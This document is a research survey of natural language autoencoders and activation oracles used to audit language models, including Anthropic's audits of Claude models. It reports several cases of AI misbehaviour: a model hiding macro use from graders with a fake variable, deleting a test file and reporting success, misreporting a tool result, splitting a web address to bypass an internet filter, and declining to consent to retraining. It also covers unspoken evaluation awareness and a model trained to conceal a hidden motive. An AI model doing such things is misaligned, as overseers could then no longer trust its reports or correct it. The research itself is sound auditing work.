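Almost all of these fine-tunes are tiny compared with the step between two released models. The copies with secret topics used rank-1 LoRA, which can push the output of each weight matrix in only one direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such a change takes 8,192 numbers to specify, or 0.05% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter still worked on copies in which fine-tuning could change every weight, well for Gemma 3 4B and less well for Qwen3 4B, but those copies had also learned just one behaviour.

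Narrow fine-tunes may be unusually easy to understand. *AuditBench* cites evidence that they alter a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, while harmful behaviour that emerges from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Model organisms that learned a behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that real post-training changes a model much more than the training that produced their organisms.

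Two studies tested larger changes between versions, and both had poor results. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on about 90 million tokens of invented documents, then trained it in two further stages. The new model adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises a test, but mostly avoids mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers built activation oracles and several other tools on the original Qwen, but none could reliably predict from the new model's activations whether the sign would appear.

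The size of the step between models may not be the reason for the poor result. Whether a model recognises that it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, which makes this recognition harder to detect than a fixed secret word. The researchers also built no tools from the fine-tuned model itself, so we can't tell whether tools from a more similar model would have worked better.

The other result is more clearly about distance. Besides the Taboo organisms, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried Qwen's NLA on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which Alibaba had trained from the same base model on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. That is about 60,000 times as much text as Donnelly and colleagues' documents. Reconstruction became so poor that the researchers judged the NLA "no longer usable". It did not change significantly on a copy of Qwen lightly fine-tuned for a more human tone. Nobody has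 published results for amounts of further training between these two, so it is unclear at what point the NLA stops working.

The amount of further training is probably not enough to predict whether an old verbalizer will work on a newer model. Llama 3.1 8B was a full release, yet its activations stayed close to Llama 3 8B's, so an old verbalizer might still work on it. For a successor trained from scratch, the verbalizer would probably need a translation between the two models' activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the activation shift before reusing an NLA, which takes only a few runs of both versions.

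An old verbalizer might still be usable on a newer model if the newer model's activations are first translated into the older model's activation space. The LessWrong post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* describes a small test of translation between unrelated models. A linear map translated 45 features of Qwen2.5 7B into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B, where Gemma's NLA described them. These descriptions were much closer to those from Qwen's own NLA than descriptions of random directions were. Mapping between two generations of models from one developer should be no harder than mapping between Qwen and Gemma, but nobody has yet tried this with an NLA that has stopped working.

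*Crosscoders* don't need an old verbalizer. They are sparse autoencoders trained on several versions at once, so they can match a feature in one version with its counterpart in another. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used them to compare Gemma 2 9B with a further-trained version, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) followed features as they appeared, rotated and faded across snapshots of a single training run. The features still need descriptions, which an explainer can write from example texts, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2's neurons, without reading either version's activations directly.

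## Claude Opus 4.6 and its training checkpoints read by natural language autoencoders

Anthropic built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit its models before release. It used them on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and then on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that followed in April. Each was Anthropic's newest model at the time, so there was no later model to describe it. In both audits, the explainer was a retrained copy of an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

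### A description that has to carry the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If it comes close, the description must have carried much of what was in the activation. Training an NLA doesn't require knowing the right descriptions in advance, whereas training an activation oracle requires questions with known answers.

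Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to reduce

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²,

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. This is the same kind of measure as Blasi Núñez and colleagues' reconstruction score, and a reconstructor that always guessed the average would get 0. If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from their average, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

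Training can't start from plain copies of the target, because a model that has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 list, for each of many text snippets, the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each list from the target's activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

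Opus 4.6 first learned to describe itself from lists written by its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The older model saw only the text, so its lists were guesses about what a model might be attending to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this adds unknown biases. The style of the lists, short paragraphs under topic headings, lasted through the rest of training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that give a smaller reconstruction error earn a higher reward. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from readable prose. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes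 more steps than the last. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not measure whether descriptions are true or useful. To see whether they improved anyway, the researchers used five tests with known answers, such as whether a description reveals something about the user that the conversation implies. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%.

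The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so these results show no sign that larger and newer models describe themselves worse. The researchers set each training budget separately and warn against reading much into the ranking. Each NLA described only its own model, so the results don't measure how well a model such as Haiku 4.5 would describe a predecessor such as Haiku 3.5.

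### An early copy reads later checkpoints

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic trained the verbalizer from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, on that snapshot's activations, and kept using it on later snapshots. Its descriptions of the later snapshots' activations still seemed relevant and useful. The card calls the verbalizer an "activation oracle", although it answers no questions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again trained the verbalizer from an earlier version of the model.

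In much of this auditing, therefore, an older checkpoint explained a newer one, q(O,N), as with the NLAs that other researchers reused on fine-tuned copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs, which usually start from a checkpoint early in post-training, also seem to work on the earlier pretrained model, in which case a newer checkpoint explains an older one. They did not study either direction carefully and give no scores.

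To measure the difference, researchers would need to train a second NLA from the final snapshot and have both NLAs describe both snapshots. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. Even for Gemma 3 27B, a small model by current standards, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours.

### Russian replies to English messages

Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English that they were up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

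The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, though that word seems the obvious cause of the Russian answer. At "next", the verbalizer described the text as opening with Russian, and at "sitting", it described the message as broken English "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

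They then ran the verbalizer over five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted mentions of languages. The verbalizer persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the model wrote any of it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not simply prone to mentioning them.

A model that suspects an ordinary English sentence came from a Russian speaker has probably learned to do so. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples had a foreign prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language. Such examples would reward a model for working out the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of exactly this kind. Proving that these examples caused the language switching would require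 retraining the model without them, but the guess was so specific that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The description at "next" was literally false, since the text opened in English, but it was useful as a report of what the model associated with the text. The verbalizer came from the same training run as its target and may have learned the same association, so some of the Russian could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. The sparse autoencoder feature is good evidence that the target's activation also contained the Russian association, because measuring a feature takes only multiplication and addition.

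Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this case to argue for explainers that work without being asked a question. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to ask an activation oracle whether the model represented this user as Russian, and if asked, the oracle might have answered yes as a guess.

Another fault also came from the training data. On a geometry problem whose answer was 24, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of frustration. At a token in the problem statement, before any calculation, the description included the words "the standard answer is 48". Training had wrongly rewarded 48 on this problem, and the model had apparently memorised it.

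### A misreported tool result

In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user the result was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Features related to deception were active, which raised the question of whether the model had meant to mislead the user.

The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception only after the model had written the false report, not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy afterward and had not planned it.

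An *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output, gave a fuller account. The model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended to both that earlier answer and the tool's output, but the earlier answer had the stronger influence. The verbalizer helped establish the timing, but the mechanism had to come from the graph, because an NLA describes what is in an activation at one point and not how the model got there.

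### Reasoning about graders in Mythos Preview

During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True. Its written output did not explain why. The verbalizer's descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and speculation about what an automated grader would check.

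In a second episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing in writing that removing a file is not modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to grading at about a tenth of the tokens, and some of them mentioned worries about a penalty for deleting tests.

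In this second case the prompt had mentioned rewards, so thoughts about grading are unsurprising. Anthropic found sparse autoencoder features for awareness of breaking a rule, but none specific to graders. It trusted the verbalizer because the grading theme recurred so often, and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have a feature for that theme. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading influenced the model's behavior.

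Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test this on Opus 4.6, in a simpler setting. The method uses the reconstructor to turn an edited description into a change to the model's activations:

h′ = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|, where Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

and α sets the strength of the change. They first tried it on a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a rhyme on "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited rabbits to mice, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese, and added the resulting Δ. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. It worked only about half the time, and since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word likelier.

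A second experiment avoids this objection. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a line in its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers edited "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no number, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer. The behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and does not reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

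### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers learn little from a safety test if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and developers mostly notice it when the model writes about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 where the model had not written about being tested.

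The researchers drew 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that conversation. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

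By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Judged by the model's own words, awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files while coding. The rate was under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

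Because one description is enough to flag a conversation, the measure is sensitive to false alarms. If the verbalizer and judge wrongly found a test at one token in a thousand, independently each time, they would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of all conversations. The low rate on real conversations means false alarms are rarer than that in ordinary use, but they could be more common on text that merely looks like an exam question. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

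Nobody can observe whether the model really takes a conversation for a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as it should under three manipulations:

- They compared evaluations with real use, as above.
- They added to the model's activations, at every layer, a direction that separates prompts about testing from prompts about conversation. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
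- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone with a sample in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the falls were within the noise.

We would expect all three results if the NLA detects suspicion. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had just added a testing direction to the activations the verbalizer reads. It shows that the verbalizer can recognise the concept when it is present. We would also expect the first and third results if the verbalizer worked out what kind of text the model was reading and added that such texts are usually tests.

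The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, and the descriptions did not mention suspicion even at tokens next to where the model had written about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. An awareness score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

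Mythos Preview showed a similar contrast between automated audits and real coding sessions. In the audits, Anthropic took descriptions at the token just before each of the model's replies. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, it found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of replies, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. It found such awareness in seven of about 2,700 replies in real coding sessions.

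### Claude Sonnet 4.6 audits an altered Haiku 3.5

The findings so far could not be checked against a known answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned to a model organism from earlier work, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive. During training, developers often score a model's answers with another model, the *reward model*. Anthropic first trained the altered Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

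The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer and stronger model than its target. The researchers chose it because it was unfamiliar with the published paper about this model organism, so it could not rely on memorisation as Haklay and colleagues found their own agent had. Sonnet could talk to the altered Haiku and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded only if its final report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the target knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

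By Anthropic's figures, auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, Sonnet got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply, which was also the best place to read the secret words in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

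So the newer model could not expose its predecessor's motive through conversation alone. It needed a reading of the predecessor's activations, which came from an explainer that was itself a copy of the predecessor. The experiment does not show whether a newer model could have read the activations as well. Testing this would require a verbalizer made from Sonnet, with an adapter for Haiku's activations.

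The NLA was trained only on general text, so any information it had about the invented study came from the altered model, either through the NLA's starting weights or through the activations it was given.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit. Ten independent audits with a 13.5% success rate would include at least one success about 77% of the time, but the overseer would still have to recognise which report was right. The NLA helped Sonnet link the odd habits to a common cause, but didn't help it find significantly more of them. When Sonnet could search only the training documents that contained the invented study, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

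### Why a copy might reveal what the original hides

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA, rather than asking the model, to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. First, a model that is asked can reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached while replying. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less material from which to draw new conclusions. Second, a deceptive model can lie in its answer. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and leaving out something that is in the activation makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer may report information that the target model would not.

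The altered Haiku is the best evidence for this. It was trained to conceal its motive, but explanations from an NLA that started from the same weights still included the motive and sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. However, the concealment was a habit trained into its replies to users, and a model that schemed without being trained to might be harder to read.

The verbalizer's incentive to report hidden content depends on how much of the activation that content takes up. Suppose a suspicion of being tested accounts for 0.2% of the variance in a model's activations. A verbalizer that never mentioned it would lose at most 0.002 of FVE, while the finished NLAs leave 0.2 to 0.4 unexplained for other reasons. The reward therefore strongly favors describing a text's main subject but only weakly favors mentioning a passing thought. In addition, about 95% of the text used to train the Claude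 NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models, so the verbalizer trained on few conversations in which its target had something to hide.

The reward also doesn't require descriptions that people can understand. The verbalizer and reconstructor come from the same model and could develop a private code, in which harmless phrases carry information that only the reconstructor can use. In early runs without the warm start, descriptions sometimes degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor, which would break a code that depended on exact wording or order. FVE fell only slightly, and the fall did not grow during training. The researchers still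 think much longer training would probably produce a private code.

A verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words, even when it has no incentive to hide it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for a behaviour as a possible example, and Goel and colleagues' adapters failed to name such triggers.

### False details and the choice of layer

Descriptions often contain false details. For the couplet about the carrot, one description included a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer's description included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Lek and colleagues found the same weakness in the public NLAs.

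The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The reward slightly favors true claims, because deleting one from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that is close to the subject harms it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle evidently still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history. The reward therefore does little to discourage the verbalizer from inventing one.

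The researchers therefore look for themes that recur at several tokens, which are more often true, and confirm them by other methods. Readers can catch a false claim about the text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking this way, and the accuracy tests covered only claims about the text. Independent researchers have since examined how much, if at all, NLA descriptions depend on the activations.

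An NLA's findings can depend on which layer it reads. The NLA that revealed the altered Haiku's motive read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through produced text about individual habits but never about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the two-thirds depth for their general tests of Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so an auditor who followed that practice would have missed the motive.

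The descriptions also become less well written as training goes on, because training doesn't reward good prose. Generating them is slow. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens.

### Use on Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports significant rates of unspoken awareness of being tested and graded. NLAs were by then a routine second stage of monitoring. Simple probes, which take far less computation, ran on every transcript during most of the model's post-training. A Claude agent then used an NLA to examine the transcripts the probes had flagged, and others that showed bad behaviour, for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with the model's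 stated reasoning.

In one such case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The description referred to a trick to bypass the filter. In another case, the model abandoned an exhaustive search after one query, and the descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left.

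The first reading is easy to believe because the trick is visible in the command itself, but others are harder to judge. During a conversation about retraining, the model calmly declined to consent and said it would not resort to sabotage, yet the descriptions included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic notes that the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections, so a verbalizer might produce such phrases whether or not the model had considered sabotage. Anthropic does not treat the descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts.

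Anthropic also compared three ways of measuring evaluation awareness in Mythos 5: NLA descriptions at 300 tokens per transcript, probes on the same activations, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly across transcripts. Audits based on real coding sessions scored like real use on the probes, but as more test-like on the NLA descriptions and in the model's own answers.

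The three may detect different aspects of awareness, or some may be inaccurate, and Anthropic can't tell which. To find out, researchers would need a model whose recognition of tests is known independently. Donnelly and colleagues' Qwen model, with its section sign, is an early attempt to build one.

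## Whether explainers read the activations or guess from the text

Anthropic's probes and NLA descriptions may have disagreed about Claude Mythos 5 because the verbalizer that writes the descriptions is itself a language model. From a few clues about a text, it can infer what a model reading that text would probably represent, whether or not the target model did. These guesses are often right, so they are hard to distinguish from actual readings of the activations.

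### A baseline that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first published in September 2025, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether the usual benchmarks can distinguish reading the activations from guessing. In these benchmarks, the target is given a short text about, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other questions cover a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, and a star's constellation.

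Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each explained their own activations using two methods. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation into a copy of the model with no further training, at each layer in turn, and counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the right answer. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the copy to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token. The baseline was the same model, given the question and the text itself instead of activations.

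| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over the six kinds of question. Neither method was better overall. For Llama, LIT beat the baseline on questions about athletes and lost on questions about food.

This doesn't prove that the verbalizers were guessing. The verbalizer and the target model have the same factual knowledge here, so a verbalizer that decodes "dollar" from the activation gives the same answer as one that decodes "United States" and supplies "dollar" from its own knowledge. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show which of the two happened.

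### Text inversion

Suppose a verbalizer receives the activation at "of" in "Paris is the capital of" and has to name the country the target is representing. The target may already have retrieved "France", in which case the verbalizer can read it from the activation. But the activation also contains information about the earlier words, so the verbalizer could instead recover "Paris" and "capital" and supply "France" from what it learned in training. This second route is called *text inversion*.

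Fine-tuning the target model to answer that Paris is the capital of Italy would separate the two routes. A verbalizer that reads the target's answer from its activations would then output "Italy", while one that reconstructs the input text and answers from its own knowledge would still output "France".

Training encourages activation oracles to reconstruct text, because more than half of their training examples require them to produce the words near an activation. In an online discussion of the method, a member of Karvonen's team defended this task, arguing that recovering a text is trivial for a model that can see it but difficult from activations alone, so the task teaches the oracle to use the activations. The task may also teach the oracle a shortcut for other questions, which is to reconstruct the text and answer from that.

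Millicent Li and colleagues tested how well the shortcut works. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations it produced, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama that had no access to those activations. The second model averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, the same as LIT. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes this two-step procedure an explanation method. One model rebuilds the text without seeing the question, and another answers from the rebuilt text, so a user can at least see what the answer was based on.

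### Facts that only one of the models knows

In their next test, which resembles the Paris and Italy example, Millicent Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, then had verbalizers that had never seen the biographies read its activations. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with a person's name, LIT got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When names and attributes were both made-up words, neither method got anything right.

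The zeros alone could mean that the activations at a person's name didn't contain the attributes. But when the verbalizer read activations from the target trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned, for example answering "France" when the target had learned "Italy".

The researchers also ran the reverse test. They trained the verbalizer on facts about people with made-up names and attributes, then had it read the original Llama, which had no information about them. The explainer was therefore a later checkpoint of its target, and a faithful one would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%, so the newer model was presenting what it had learned in training as its predecessor's knowledge. Even random guesses from the list of possible values,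 which would be right at least a tenth of the time because each attribute had at most ten, would depend on that training, since only the verbalizer had learned the list.

Ministral could name 85% of the currencies from the text, but it got none right when it read Llama's activations with LIT. It apparently couldn't extract even the clues it needed to guess. Llama got 79% right from its own activations. The adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* later worked much better across model families, so the problem was probably in translating activations between the two models.

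### Secrets that never appear in the text

Karvonen and colleagues answered the criticism by testing their oracles on information absent from the text, such as the secret words of fine-tuned models. Their test on the tastes of fictional people was a version of the shuffled-biographies test. The open models' oracles got only about 14% right on this test, but untrained copies of the models got about 5%, and text inversion can't explain the improvement.

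Explainers that can uncover secrets a model was trained to hide may not succeed on ordinary models, because such training can leave an unusually strong trace. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that oracles are good at noticing such traces. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing visibly changed.

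They therefore tried the public oracle for Qwen3 32B on ordinary reasoning. In one experiment, the model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its work on the complete puzzles and spliced them into its work on the incomplete ones, so that the same words appeared in both contexts. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both contexts on whether information was missing. A probe on the same activations would show whether they encoded the difference between the puzzles.

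In another experiment, the researchers edited the reasoning that came before a model changed its mind, giving it a different reason for the change. The oracle's explanation changed to match the new reason in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of these tests were too harsh. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any question, so their accuracy understates what they can detect. When one oracle was tested on detecting flattery of the user, its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.60 on their own version of the task. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle's average grade for explaining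 changes of mind rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it read the last 50 tokens instead of one. The higher grade was better than Qwen3 8B's with the full text.

They also changed the training to discourage text inversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Oracles trained on these questions scored 0.310 on a new benchmark, where 0 is chance, up from 0.244 with the old questions.

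### Whether an oracle knows when it is guessing

An overseer could tolerate guesses if the oracle marked them as guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this using 20 secret words for each of four oracles, with 6,000 samples per method. The text never contained the secret word, so an oracle that rebuilt the text would be wrong. Without activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

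The researchers compared several ways of getting an answer and a confidence level from the oracle. The oracle either named the word freely or chose it from a list of the 20 words. For confidence, the researchers either had it state a number from 0 to 100 or asked the question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

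| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, chosen from list | Calibration error, stated number | Calibration error, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.582 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.783 | 0.177 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.562 | 0.134 |

All four oracles did far better than 5%, so they were reading something from the activations. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", but in a third to a half of these cases the oracle picked the right word from the list, so the free answers understated what the oracles could identify. Some wrong answers copied a word from the prompt, which is clearly text inversion.

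The oracles' stated confidence scores were useless. Gemma 2 9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6's gave higher numbers when it was wrong. Agreement among samples was much more informative. In a similar test, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the answers.

In a real audit, a list of candidates is rarely available because nobody knows what the model is hiding. Agreement between samples is also limited evidence, because an oracle can make the same guess every time. Such a guess would be wrong in the secret-word test, but in the Paris example all 20 samples might be "France" without the oracle having read it from the activations.

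### Concepts that a retrained oracle stops reporting

One might expect an oracle trained on a model's own activations to read that model best. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), a study from July, the opposite happened. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. For the copies trained only to give hints about their word, the rates of naming it were:

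- 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen
- 71% for oracles trained on copies that hid a different word
- 35% for oracles trained on copies that hid the same word.

When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and all the oracles were worse at reading those copies.

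A probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to output the word. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in the activations throughout training but was almost never the answer to a question.

The oracle trained on the predecessor read the newer model much better than the oracle trained on the newer model did, which bears on the choice between an old verbalizer and a new one. Every oracle started from the original Qwen's weights and only the training activations differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of a model with its predecessor. But it shows that matching an explainer more closely to its target can make it worse at reporting content that is present in all of the target's activations. An NLA might develop the same fault, since its reconstructor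 can learn to add such content even when the explanation omits it. The fault is not inevitable, because the NLA made from Anthropic's altered Haiku 3.5 did report the hidden motive.

### Recognising a writer's native language

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) used the text-only baseline to look for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They took 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages and removed any that gave away the writer's native language. Qwen3 8B had to name that language, once from the essay and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at a few random points in the essay. They worded the question in 32 ways and ran the same test for the ages of bloggers and the periods of old books. Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text under almost every wording.

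This is better evidence than most that the explainer reads the activations, because text inversion could only have recovered parts of an essay that Qwen had already been given in full. But the NLA's training began with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much better at interpreting text, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to comment on a writer's background.

Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate on the test than Qwen with the descriptions. If Opus were the verbalizer for Qwen's activations, it might recover a few phrases of an essay, infer from them that the writer was Thai or Japanese, and appear to have found that knowledge in Qwen.

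Training an NLA for longer can also favour text inversion. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps, but the scores for the periods of books and for methods of solving maths problems then declined, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description can be rewarded for repeating the text. One variant of their NLA read 12 neighbouring positions, and its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the variant. Copying could therefore produce most of the reconstruction score, though the variant did no worse than the standard version on most of the other tests.

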